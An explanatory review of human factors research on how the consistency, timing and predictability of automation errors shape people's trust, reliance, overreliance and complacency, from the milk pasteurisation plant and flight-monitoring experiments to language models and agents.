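# How the consistency and error patterns of automated systems shape trust, overreliance and complacency

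## Trust, reliance and complacency, and the ways automated systems err

Automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Autopilots, collision alarms, navigation apps and chatbots are all examples, and all make mistakes, so their users have to judge when to rely on them and when to check them. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have investigated this judgement since the 1970s. Many of their experiments varied only how often a system was right, but people also respond to the type, timing, size and predictability of its errors. As a result, people can trust and check two equally accurate systems to very different degrees.

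People can depend on automation too much, which is usually called misuse, or too little, which is called disuse. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, gives an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

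### Five terms and how researchers measure them

| Term | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A person's attitude that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain | Ratings on a questionnaire |
| Reliance | Behaviour: acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it | Share of advice accepted; use of automatic control |
| Overreliance | Relying on a system where it is wrong, or where checking would have been worth the cost | Share of wrong advice accepted |
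| Complacency | Monitoring a system less than some standard requires, so that the person misses its failures or notices them late | Missed failures; slow detection; frequency of checks |
| Automation bias | Following a system's recommendation, or its silence, in place of other available evidence | Errors made while contrary evidence was in view |

A delivery driver's use of a navigation app can illustrate the differences between trust, reliance, overreliance, complacency and automation bias. On the way home she trusts the app but doesn't rely on it. She thinks it is excellent, but leaves it off because typing the address takes longer than the app would save. In a strange town at night she relies on the app without trusting it, because she thinks it is poor but has no map. At a junction with no signs, she follows the app the wrong way. This is overreliance because she acted on a wrong output,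 but it is neither complacency nor automation bias, because she was paying attention and nothing in view contradicted the route. Her firm asks drivers to glance at the satellite signal every ten minutes. On a motorway she knows by heart, she forgets for an hour and finds out late that the signal had gone. That is complacency by her firm's standard, but she wasn't relying on the app because she was driving from memory. If she sees a "road closed" sign and drives past it because the app shows the road as open, that is automation bias, even if the app was right and last week's road crew had left the sign behind.

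Questionnaires are the easiest way to measure trust. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to assess competent use of generative AI, describes a 12-item trust scale and a three-item short form that researchers have validated for current AI applications. Scores on both changed when experimenters varied how trustworthy a system was, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on it. But people don't always act on their intentions, and someone who scores high may still have poor judgement.

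Counting how often people accept advice gets closer to behaviour, but the simplest counts mislead. Suppose an AI answers seven of ten yes-or-no questions correctly. Anna accepts all seven correct answers and one wrong one. Ben accepts five correct answers and all three wrong ones. Both agree with the AI eight times out of ten, yet Anna finishes with nine right answers and Ben with five. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to improve on raw agreement as a measure. Twenty of them asked for the person's own answer before showing the AI's advice. This lets researchers count how often people who began wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who began right reject wrong advice. It also separates people who changed their answer because of the advice from people who already agreed with it. However, 20 of the 22 studies tested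 novices, many of them crowd workers on tasks outside their expertise. The review also found little work on how reliance develops over time, which is a serious gap for research on the timing of errors.

Complacency is the hardest to measure, because a missed failure does not prove that someone checked too seldom. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A person with several tasks may be right to look away from a system that rarely fails, so researchers need a standard for how often it is sensible to check. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* computes one for a flight simulation in which one of the tasks is automated, and assigns a penalty to the way people divide their attention. In earlier data, the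 model's penalties were higher for people whose automation had constant, high reliability.

### Why ratings and behaviour diverge

Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, directly recorded how often people checked an automated system. Sixty younger and sixty older adults spent an hour in a simulated farm vehicle, keeping a drifting square centred by hand while an automatic system warned them of deer. The view ahead stayed hidden unless they held down the space bar, so each press was a check on the warning system. The older adults rated their trust higher than the younger adults did, but they also looked outside more often when an alarm was on, the opposite of what their ratings would suggest.

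Lee and See explain such gaps by describing several steps between beliefs about a system and reliance on it. Beliefs shape trust, which is an attitude; trust helps to form an intention to rely on the system; and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the system and confidence in one's own skill also shape the intention, and a shortage of time can block the action. Self-confidence seems to matter a good deal. In one study they describe, a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one.

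Students interviewed in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) cited invented facts and weak mathematics as reasons to distrust AI, but used it anyway. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." They used AI because it was available, even though their trust in it stayed low. Interviews cannot show how common this is.

Questionnaires about a person's general tendencies can be even worse guides to how well they monitor automation. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency-proneness detected 53.4% of the failures of a system with constant reliability, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Trusting people may adjust their trust better, or the scale may have measured liking for technology, with little connection to monitoring.

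### What trust rests on

Lee and See describe three bases of trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does, including its record and predictability. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within their intent. The delivery driver might trust her app because it found the last forty addresses (performance) and because she knows it draws on live traffic reports (process). But if its designers had cars in mind and she drives a tall van under low bridges, her trust has no basis in purpose, even though the app found those forty addresses on other roads. Trust that rests on only one basis tends to be volatile.

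They also offer three ways to judge whether trust is appropriate. Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. For example, someone has poor resolution if their trust rating rises only from 5.0 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale while a system improves from 60% to 95% correct. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function (functional specificity) or moment (temporal specificity).

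Trust can be well calibrated overall and still be badly wrong in particular places. Suppose the app finds 95% of addresses in the old town and 45% on new estates, and the driver delivers equally to both, so its overall rate is 70%. If she expects 70% everywhere, her trust matches the app's overall performance but is too low in the old town and too high on the estates. She lacks functional specificity, which she can acquire only if the errors have a pattern and she gets to see it.

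### The same error rate with different errors

Many different sequences of success and failure can produce the same error rate. Sanchez illustrated this with two imaginary systems that are both 70% accurate over ten cases. In a simplified version, the Early system gets cases 1, 2 and 3 wrong, and the Late system gets cases 8, 9 and 10 wrong.

| Share correct so far | Case 1 | Case 3 | Case 5 | Case 7 | Case 9 | Case 10 |
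|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early system | 0% | 0% | 40% | 57% | 67% | 70% |
| Late system | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 70% |

The Late system gets the first seven cases right and the last three wrong. A user who stops checking its answers during the first seven catches none of the errors. The Early system gets the first three cases wrong, so a user may give up on it by then and lose the seven correct answers that follow.

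The evidence conflicts on whether early or late errors damage trust more. Lee and See cite work in which trust held up better when reliability started high and fell than when it started low and rose. Sanchez found that late errors reduced trust more. The deer-warning system in that study made 11 errors in 240 fifteen-second events, an accuracy of 95.4%. One group met the errors throughout the hour, another only in the first half, and a third only in the second half. The second-half group gave lower trust ratings at the end than either of the others. Recent errors may weigh more, or half an hour of perfect operation may have raised expectations that the errors then broke. The design cannot separate these explanations because participants rated the system only once, at the end. A single recent error is not enough to explain the result, however, because the group with errors throughout also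 met its last one at minute 58 and still gave higher ratings.

Errors can also differ in type while their timing stays the same. If the ten cases are ten stretches of road on which the system should warn of hazards, three false alarms cause needless stops and give the driver a reason to doubt the alarm, whereas three misses expose her to collisions and give her a reason to doubt that the road is clear when the alarm is silent. In alarm research, compliance means acting as if there is a problem when the alarm sounds. Reliance means acting as if all is well when the alarm is silent, which is a narrower sense than the one defined above.

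Users need to check less when they can predict a system's errors. Suppose a system gets three of ten cases wrong. If the errors fall at random, the user has to check all ten cases to be sure of catching them. If the errors all fall on new estates and she knows it, she can check just those three and get all ten right with the system's help. A system's error boundary is the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. According to Lee and See, the effect of a fault on trust depends as much on its predictability as on its size, and people will use faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

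### Four meanings of consistency

People use "consistent" to describe at least four properties of automated systems. One is steady reliability over time, meaning that the share of correct results stays the same from week to week. A system that is right 7% of the time every week is as consistent in this sense as one that is right 70% of the time every week.

People can also work around a fault of constant size if they know about it. A kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too heavy never gives a correct weight, but a cook who knows the offset can subtract it. A scale that is right on most days and wrong by an unknown amount on the rest is correct more often, but it may be harder to use.

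A system can also give the same answer every time it is asked the same question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a related measure for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions in other software. They run each task several times, compute (2*p* − 1)² from the share of successful runs, *p*, and average the result over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in seven of ten attempts at every task scores (1.4 − 1)², or 0.16. A second agent that always completes the same seven of ten tasks and always fails the other three scores 1, because *p* is either 1 or 0 for each task. Both succeed in 70% of attempts, but only the second has failures that a user could learn to expect. The score depends only on whether each run succeeds, so an agent that fails a task in a different way on every run still counts as perfectly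 consistent on that task.

In its last sense, consistency means keeping the same tone, politeness and degree of assurance, which is not evidence that a system is consistently accurate. Lee and See mention research in which software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant people, while more tentative software appealed to submissive people. They warn that people may form distorted expectations of a computer's performance from its etiquette.

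A system can have some of these properties without the others. The faulty kitchen scale has a constant error and repeats its answers, but its readings are never correct. A weather service can be right on 80% of days year after year, though nobody can tell which days it will get wrong. A chatbot can keep the same calm tone while giving different answers to the same question on Monday and Tuesday.

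### Language models and agents

Most of the older experiments used systems with few possible outputs, such as an alarm or a pump setting. Language models write text in reply to almost any request, and many agents use them to choose actions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that conversational form, complex text and versatility make overreliance harder to measure, and that fluent prose may worsen automation bias. A user may accept one sentence of an open-ended answer, rewrite the next and overlook a third, which a count of accepted advice does not capture. Some researchers therefore study the interaction itself. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identifies five patterns of user behaviour that correspond to measured overreliance. Outputs also vary, so a request that fails once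 may succeed when repeated. Users often get no information from outside the system about whether its answer was correct. The drivers in Sanchez's simulator learned of a collision within seconds, whereas a tenant who asks a chatbot to summarise a lease may never find out that the summary left out a clause.

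## Constant and varying faults in a simulated milk pasteurisation plant

In some of the most cited experiments on faults and trust, Bonnie Muir, John Lee (later co-author of the Lee and See review) and the psychologist Neville Moray asked people to run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. They made the plant's automatic controllers go wrong in different ways.

### The plant and its faults

*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes a rebuilt version of the simulation, in which raw milk flows into a vat and a pump sends it through a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised. Cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator tries to pasteurise as much as possible without letting the vat run empty, which shuts the plant down. She can enter a pump rate herself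 or switch to an automatic controller, which matches the pump to the incoming flow, but she always sets the heater by hand. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), the version that Lee and Moray used in 1992 had two pumps and one heater, and operators could run each of them automatically or manually.

This choice lets researchers measure trust and reliance separately. Operators rate their trust in the pump after a run, while the computer records how long they left it on automatic.

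*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reported two experiments on the plant. In the one that Jieun Lee later repeated, six male engineering students ran nine versions of it. A control fault made the pump deliver the wrong amount of milk, and a display fault made the screen show the wrong rate. Each kind of fault could be absent, constant or variable, and the nine versions covered every combination. For both kinds, the students trusted the pump most when the fault was absent, less when it was constant and least when it was variable.

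Lee and See conclude from this work and a later study by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh that a small fault with unpredictable results can damage trust more than a large constant one. They reason that operators can learn to allow for a constant fault.

The fault sizes in Jieun Lee's version show how this could work. Suppose the operator wants 20 litres a second. A pump that always delivers 10% too much gives her 22 litres, but she can get 20 by typing 18.2. If the pump instead errs at random, with a standard deviation of 2%, it will nearly always deliver between 19 and 21 litres. Its average error is about 0.3 litres, compared with 2 litres for the constant fault, but she can't correct it because she doesn't know whether the next error will be too high or too low.

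In the 1996 study, the students' trust grew from run to run when the pump had no fault or a constant one, but not when the fault was variable. This fits the explanation that they were learning to allow for the constant fault, although they may simply have got used to it.

Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the pump reduced the students' trust, even when it had no effect on the system's overall performance. Distrust also spread from one function of a component to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. For example, an operator who notices that pump A is showing the wrong rate may also start to doubt its pumping, but still trust pump B.

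### How trust changes after a fault

One rating cannot show whether trust is falling or recovering, so Lee and Moray collected ratings repeatedly and modelled them as a time series. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives their 1992 equation:

Trust(*t*) = φ₁ Trust(*t*−1) + A₁ Performance(*t*) + A₁φ₂ Performance(*t*−1) + A₂ Fault(*t*) + A₂φ₃ Fault(*t*−1) + a(*t*)

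Here *t* is the current run and *t*−1 the previous one. The coefficient φ₁ sets how much earlier trust carries over, A₁ and A₂ weight the plant's performance and faults, and φ₂ and φ₃ account for the continuing effects of the previous run's performance and faults. The last term is random variation. Because faults have their own term, a fault can lower trust even in a run with good output.

A simpler first-order equation keeps the main idea, which is that trust moves only part of the way to a new level after each run:

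new trust = old trust + *k* × (target − old trust)

The target is the level where trust would settle if the pump kept behaving as it did in the latest run, and *k* is the share of the gap between current trust and the target that closes after each run. In this invented example, trust is scored from 0 to 100, the target is 90 after a run without a fault and 40 after a run with one, and *k* is 0.4. An operator's trust starts at 90. A fault in run 3 lowers it to 90 + 0.4 × (40 − 90) = 70. If run 4 has no fault, her trust rises to 70 + 0.4 × (90 − 70) = 78.

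| Trust after each run (invented numbers) | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 | Run 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fault in run 3 | 90 | 70 | 78 | 83 | 86 | 87 |
| Lasting fault from run 3 | 90 | 70 | 58 | 51 | 46 | 44 |
| Lasting fault that the operator corrects for from run 5 | 90 | 70 | 58 | 67 | 72 | 75 |

In the last row the fault is still there, but the operator has learned to work around it, which raises the target to 80. Lee and See describe a similar pattern in the experiments. Trust fell after a temporary failure and then recovered, but when the fault was permanent, trust kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

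The simple equation uses the same *k* whether trust rises or falls, which is probably wrong. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* cites several studies in which failures changed trust much more than successes did. If *k* stays at 0.4 when trust falls but drops to 0.2 when it rises, the trust of the operator who met a single fault recovers to only 80 by run 6, compared with 86 in the table. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) models this asymmetry by switching between several linear equations, with coefficients fitted to each person.

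In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), John Lee tested the approach in four experiments on the plant. In the first, the effects of both temporary and continuous faults on trust were spread over several trials. In the second, a time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the three automatic controllers.

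That is a good fit, but it is for reliance, so it doesn't show how well the 1992 equation predicts trust. Some of the fit also comes from the individual biases, which allow for some operators using automation more than others whatever their ratings. The third experiment gives some reason to take these biases seriously, because they corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation. The same model also described operators' choices in that experiment, under different faults.

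### Self-confidence and the switch to manual control

An operator who doubts the automatic pump still has to decide whether she could do better herself. Lee and Moray (1994) found that people leaned towards manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low, and towards the automatic controller when their self-confidence was low. People can misjudge how their own performance compares with the automation's. Lee and See describe a study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

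Jieun Lee asked ten engineering students to rate their trust and self-confidence in each of the nine versions of the plant, giving 90 pairs of ratings. Trust was higher than self-confidence in 33 pairs, and in those runs the students left the pump on automatic 31% of the time and adjusted it by hand 19 times on average. Self-confidence was higher in 49 pairs, and in those runs they left the pump on automatic 25% of the time and adjusted it by hand 45 times. The difference is in the expected direction, but each student contributed nine pairs, so a few people with strong habits could account for much of it.

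Self-confidence can also determine whether trust recovers. For example, the operator whose trust fell to 70 after a single fault might use the automatic pump only while she trusts it more than she trusts herself. If her self-confidence is 60, she leaves the pump on automatic and sees it work, so her trust is back to 86 three runs later. If her self-confidence is 75, she switches to manual control. She no longer sees how the automatic pump performs, so her trust stays at 70 and she has no reason to switch back.

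Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust did not fully recover in the 1992 experiment after the automation improved. It applies mainly to automation that carries out actions. Someone who ignores a system that marks possible targets on a screen can still see whether the marks are right, but a pump operator learns about the pump's controller only by using it. She can switch it back on to test it, but she may lose some milk. Lee and See note that people sometimes sacrifice performance to find out how a system behaves.

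The same loop can turn small differences between people into large ones. Two operators with self-confidence ratings of 69 and 71 would diverge after the single fault. In Jieun Lee's first replication of the 1996 experiment, three of the nine operators in the analysis used only manual pump control and another three used only the automatic controller. Either a feedback loop or a fixed preference for one mode could produce such a split.

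Operators who distrust a controller but keep using it tend to watch it more closely. In John Lee's fourth experiment, operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it, and Muir and Moray also found that monitoring fell as trust rose. Operators who trust a controller may therefore miss some of its faults, so their trust can keep growing while the faults continue.

### Failures in succession and at intervals

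Faults can also differ in spacing. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2000), in *Dynamics of Trust in Automated Systems Dependent on Occurrence Patterns of Malfunctions*, held the total failure rate constant and compared successive malfunctions with malfunctions that came at intervals. They inferred trust from behaviour, including how long operators took to decide and how often they intervened. Successive malfunctions reduced trust, while spaced ones had little effect. Under this report's definitions, these behaviours measure reliance, so workload or caution could also have influenced them.

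The updating equation predicts part of this result. With the invented numbers above, three faults in a row take trust from 90 to 70, then 58, then 51. With three good runs between faults, trust never drops below 67. But the equation also implies that both patterns do the same total damage, if we measure damage by adding up how far trust falls short of 90 in every run, including the recovery afterwards. The totals are equal because the spaced faults cause shallower dips but keep trust below 90 for longer. If spaced malfunctions really do almost no harm, the equation must be incomplete.

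The switch to manual control could supply the missing part. An operator with a self-confidence of 60 would take over after the second of the three successive faults, when her trust has fallen to 58, and might never see the pump recover. With spaced faults she would never take over. People may also treat an isolated failure as bad luck but three in a row as a sign that something has broken. This would often be sensible, since a broken part tends to cause failures in a row.

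Experience with a system seems to help operators regain trust in it after failures. In a second experiment, Abe and colleagues compared more and less experienced operators after several malfunctions in a row. The experienced operators regained their trust quickly, while the others' trust fluctuated and settled only gradually. Operators who have seen a system perform well for a long time may treat a short series of failures as an exception.

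The same researchers later tried a similar series in a driving simulator. *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* (Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, 2002) reports an experiment in which eight employees of a Japanese research institute each drove 15 trials with a collision warning system. The system gave false alarms in trials 7 to 9 and worked correctly in the rest. Trust ratings fell during those three trials and did not return to their earlier level over the last six. The drivers also continued to brake more slowly when the warning sounded than they had before the false alarms. Nobody experienced spaced false alarms, so the experiment cannot show whether it mattered that they came in succession, but it does show that trust can stay low for some time even when people continue to see the system working. The drivers had no manual mode to switch to, so the loss of information under manual control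 cannot explain every case of slow recovery.

### The order in which trust develops

Muir also used the plant to test her theory that trust in a machine grows in the same order as trust in a partner. She based it on research by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna on close relationships, in which people first trust a partner because the partner's actions are predictable, then because they see the partner as a dependable person, and finally out of faith that the partner will continue to care for them in new situations.

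Researchers test Muir's proposed order by asking operators at several stages how predictable the pump is, how dependably it does its job and how much faith they have that it would cope with other situations in future. They then check which rating best predicts overall trust at each stage. In 1996, faith was the best predictor at first, followed by dependability and then predictability, the reverse of the order Muir proposed.

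Lee and See attribute the reversal to what the operators knew. At the start, the operators had read a description of what the automation was for but had seen little of how it performed, so they could base their trust only on its purpose. On this view, trust does not develop in fixed stages, and its basis depends on the information people have at the time.

Neither order held up in two replications reported in Jieun Lee's thesis, both with students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. The first had 12 men, three of whom Lee excluded because they let the vat run empty. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage. After the operators first used the automatic pump, dependability alone accounted for 90% of the variance in their trust, compared with 45% for faith and 42% for predictability. The second had six women and six men, all engineering students, and Lee excluded two for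 the same reason. Dependability was again the best predictor, except at the end of training, when faith was.

Lee and colleagues published a replication in 2021, and *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reported two more experiments. In both, dependability best predicted trust at first, and predictability and faith became important later. These reports are not fully independent, since they share authors, and Jieun Lee notes that the results of the thesis's second replication draw partly on the work of Long and colleagues.

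The evidence against both proposed orders is fairly strong, but the case for dependability is weaker. Asking people how far they can count on a pump to do its job is very close to asking how far they trust it, so the two answers would probably match regardless of what trust was based on. The ratings of predictability and dependability were also so closely related at two stages of the first replication that the regression could not separate them well. Nine or ten people are too few to rank three overlapping predictors with much confidence.

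A second finding failed to replicate. Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on the pump's competence, which operators judged partly by whether it produced the flow they had requested. In both of Jieun Lee's replications, trust depended more on "responsibility", a questionnaire term that included whether the pump kept the right volume in the vat. The Japanese students used the automatic pump far more, for 64% of the time in the first replication and 27% in the second, compared with 12% in 1996. Someone who leaves the pump on automatic is not requesting a particular flow, and may care more about whether the whole plant is running well.

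### Whether variable faults still do more harm

FORRT's entry on *Trust in automation. Part II* in an online atlas of replications lists the 2021 paper as a failed replication. Jieun Lee's thesis tested the effect of fault variability again and found mixed results, so the label could mislead readers into thinking that all of the 1996 results failed to replicate, including the greater harm from variable faults. The table gives average trust out of 100, calculated from the means for the nine versions of the plant.

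| Average trust | No fault | Constant fault | Variable fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control faults, first replication | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Control faults, second replication | 81 | 76 | 81 |
| Display faults, first replication | 83 | 79 | 75 |
| Display faults, second replication | 84 | 80 | 75 |

For display faults, the averages fell in the same order as in 1996. The effect was small, explaining about 3% of the variance in the first replication and 6% in the second. For overall trust, only the difference between no fault and a variable fault was statistically significant. The second replication also asked the students how far they trusted the pump's control. Their answers averaged 69 with a variable display fault, significantly lower than the 79 with a constant one. This supports the idea that unpredictable faults damage trust more, and it fits the 1996 finding that distrust spreads within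 a component, because a fault in the display reduced trust in the pumping.

The replications did not reproduce the 1996 order for control faults. Trust was lowest with the constant fault in both replications, although the differences were not statistically significant. In the first replication, trust grew from run to run with no fault and with a variable fault, but not with a constant one. In 1996 it had grown with the constant fault but not with the variable one.

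Operators also successfully pasteurised less of the milk with a constant control fault than with a variable one. They pasteurised 91% against 95% in the first replication, and 84% against 89% in the second. If they had been correcting for the constant fault, it should have reduced output little or not at all.

The operators probably did not understand the fault well enough to correct for it. After the first replication, nine of the 12 men said they had noticed something was wrong, but they could not tell control faults from display faults. The faults may also have been harder to see than in 1996. Jieun Lee set the pump's default rate at 20 litres a second, while a picture of the original screen shows 80. A random error of 2% is 0.4 litres at a rate of 20 and 1.6 litres at 80. Many operators may have mistaken a variable fault of 0.4 litres for normal operation, while the constant fault of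 2 litres lost them milk, and they could see the loss in their score.

The replications are therefore a poor test of whether people forgive a constant fault once they have learned to correct for it, but they suggest that constancy helps people little if they haven't identified the fault.

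## Steady reliability and missed failures in monitoring tasks

Operators in the pasteurisation plant checked the automatic pump less as they came to trust it, and a system that performs consistently may give people the least reason to check. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested this idea in a flight simulation where an automatic monitor's reliability either stayed constant or varied. People caught far more of the monitor's failures when its reliability varied. The kind of variability that can damage trust may therefore help people supervise automation better.

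### Three flight tasks at once

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) covers two experiments with 40 participants in total and describes the first in detail. In that experiment, 24 adults aged 19 to 43 did three tasks at the same time. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, switched pumps on and off to hold the fuel in two tanks at a set level, and watched four temperature and pressure gauges, pressing a key when a pointer moved out of range.

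An automatic routine did most of the gauge monitoring. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. When the routine detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. After that, the fault cleared whether or not the person had noticed it.

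| Automation | Malfunctions it caught per block | Malfunctions left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 9 and 14 in alternate blocks | 7 and 2 in alternate blocks |

Half the people with constant reliability had the high level and half had the low one, so the automation's reliability averaged about 72% in both the constant and variable groups. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions. The experimenters told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, but warned that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters shut the automation off.

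People detected 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. When the automation shut off, the constant group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the variable group.

Both groups had detected most malfunctions when they did the task by hand, so greater skill doesn't explain the variable group's advantage. The groups also responded equally fast and did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the variable group had not gained its advantage by neglecting those tasks. In the second experiment, people only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly all the failures whether reliability was constant or variable.

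Surprisingly, among people with constant automation, those whose system missed two malfunctions per block did not differ significantly in detecting failures from those whose system missed seven. This suggests that the automation's consistency mattered more than its level of reliability. But each subgroup probably had only about six people, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

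The effect was large enough to change which automation worked best with a human supervisor. If the 33% detection rate applied at both constant levels, the automation and the person together would catch the following shares of malfunctions.

| Automation | Caught by the automation alone | Caught by the automation or the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 87.5% | 92% |
| Constant, low reliability | 56% | 71% |
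| Variable reliability | 72% | 95% |

The variable automation would do slightly better than the constant high-reliability automation, even though it made more than twice as many errors. A routine that caught 99% of malfunctions would beat all three even with nobody watching it, so the comparison is not a reason to build worse automation.

### Why people might look less at steady automation

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the result from the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer. She used the term "premature cognitive commitment" for a mindset that people form when they first encounter something in a particular context, and that strengthens each time they encounter it again in the same way. Routine, repetition and very high or very low workloads encourage it. For example, someone might decide in the first few minutes that the automatic monitor is good enough. If every later block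 is like the first, she has no reason to reconsider. But her first impression no longer fits if the monitor goes from missing two malfunctions to missing seven.

Langer's idea explains why the groups started close together and then moved apart, but it is worse at explaining why people did so well when the gauges were their only task. The automation was just as repetitive then, and people could have formed the same first impression of it.

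Parasuraman and Manzey base their later account, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, on competition for attention. This explains the single-task result more easily, because people with nothing else to do have attention to spare for the gauges. Their account also includes a feedback loop, in which people look away, see no bad consequences and learn that looking away is safe. The simulation made this easy to learn, because a fault that someone missed soon disappeared, and the green light had been on throughout. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that the problem affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not solve it.

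However, competition for attention does not by itself explain why variable reliability helped, because both groups had the same other tasks. Changes in how often the automation failed may have drawn people's attention back to it. They may also have made each check of the gauges more useful, because a person could learn from it how reliable the automation currently was, as well as whether a gauge was out of range. If this second explanation is right, the variable group was responding sensibly to uncertainty, and the constant group may not have fallen into any special mindset. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

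The gauges were to one side of the manual tasks, which might also have affected monitoring. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved them to the centre of the screen. Six non-pilots used automation that was consistently 87.5% reliable, and another six used automation whose reliability alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. Monitoring was again poor with constant reliability but not with variable reliability, and neither group showed signs of trading one task off against another. Moving the gauges therefore did not remove the effect, but groups of six are too small to show whether the move reduced it slightly.

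A more practical way to interrupt steady automation is to give the task back to the person for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that this improved monitoring, whether a preset model or the person's own performance determined the change. Designers could use this method without making the automation less reliable.

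More recently, Stasch and Mack, in *When automation fails*, studied how automation interacts with a trade-off between stability and flexibility. People who concentrate on one task are harder to distract, but they may be slower to notice when another task needs attention. Earlier experiments had examined this trade-off only when people did every task by hand. The trade-off is directly relevant to the gauge experiment, where the instruction to focus on the joystick and fuel encouraged stability, but catching failures required flexibility.

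### Rare failures and more capable automation

Even the better automation in the 1993 experiment missed 12 malfunctions an hour. By contrast, an autopilot or a ship's satellite receiver may work for months between failures, so its users may never have seen the failure they are supposed to catch.

Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 paper, *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, reports an experiment in which the automation failed only once. People were less likely to notice the failure when they had other tasks to do than when they only had to monitor the system. When they had other tasks, they were also less likely to notice the failure if it happened late in the session than if it happened early.

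In two studies reported in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007), participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and had to detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring. Monitoring also got worse as participants gained experience with the system, and was worse when the monitoring task was more complex. Participants trusted more reliable systems more and monitored them less well.

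This seems to conflict with the 1993 finding that the level of constant reliability made no difference. But automation that is right 56% or 87.5% of the time fails often enough that anyone watching will see it. The gap between those two levels may matter much less than the gap between frequent failures and almost none. The small subgroups in the earlier experiment could also have hidden an effect.

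People can learn less about rare failures from a long record of success than they might think. Someone who has seen a system handle 300 cases without an error can be fairly confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. But she can't tell whether it fails once in 200 cases or once in 20,000, and that difference may affect how often she should check it.

Experiments with one failure are more realistic, but they give less information about each person. A participant either catches the failure or misses it, and the result may depend on when they happened to look at the display as well as how carefully they were watching.

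Failures are also harder to handle when the automation does more of the work. *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on what happens as automation moves from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. When the automation did more, people generally performed better and had a lower workload as long as it worked, but they performed worse and understood the situation less well when it failed. These problems were most likely to appear when the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions.

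The meta-analysis suggests that the gauge experiment was a hard case for human supervisors, because the computer both detected and corrected faults, much as an AI agent might, and left people with nothing to do until it failed. But the meta-analysis compared degrees of automation, so it doesn't test whether constant reliability is worse than variable reliability.

### When a missed failure is evidence of complacency

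Neville Moray, who had worked on the pasteurisation experiments, and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to how researchers used the word "complacency". They argued that a missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the person checked less often than was optimal. Even someone who divides her attention optimally among several displays will miss some events on the ones she isn't looking at. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the term in safety investigations, quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They thought the fault might lie in the design of the system.

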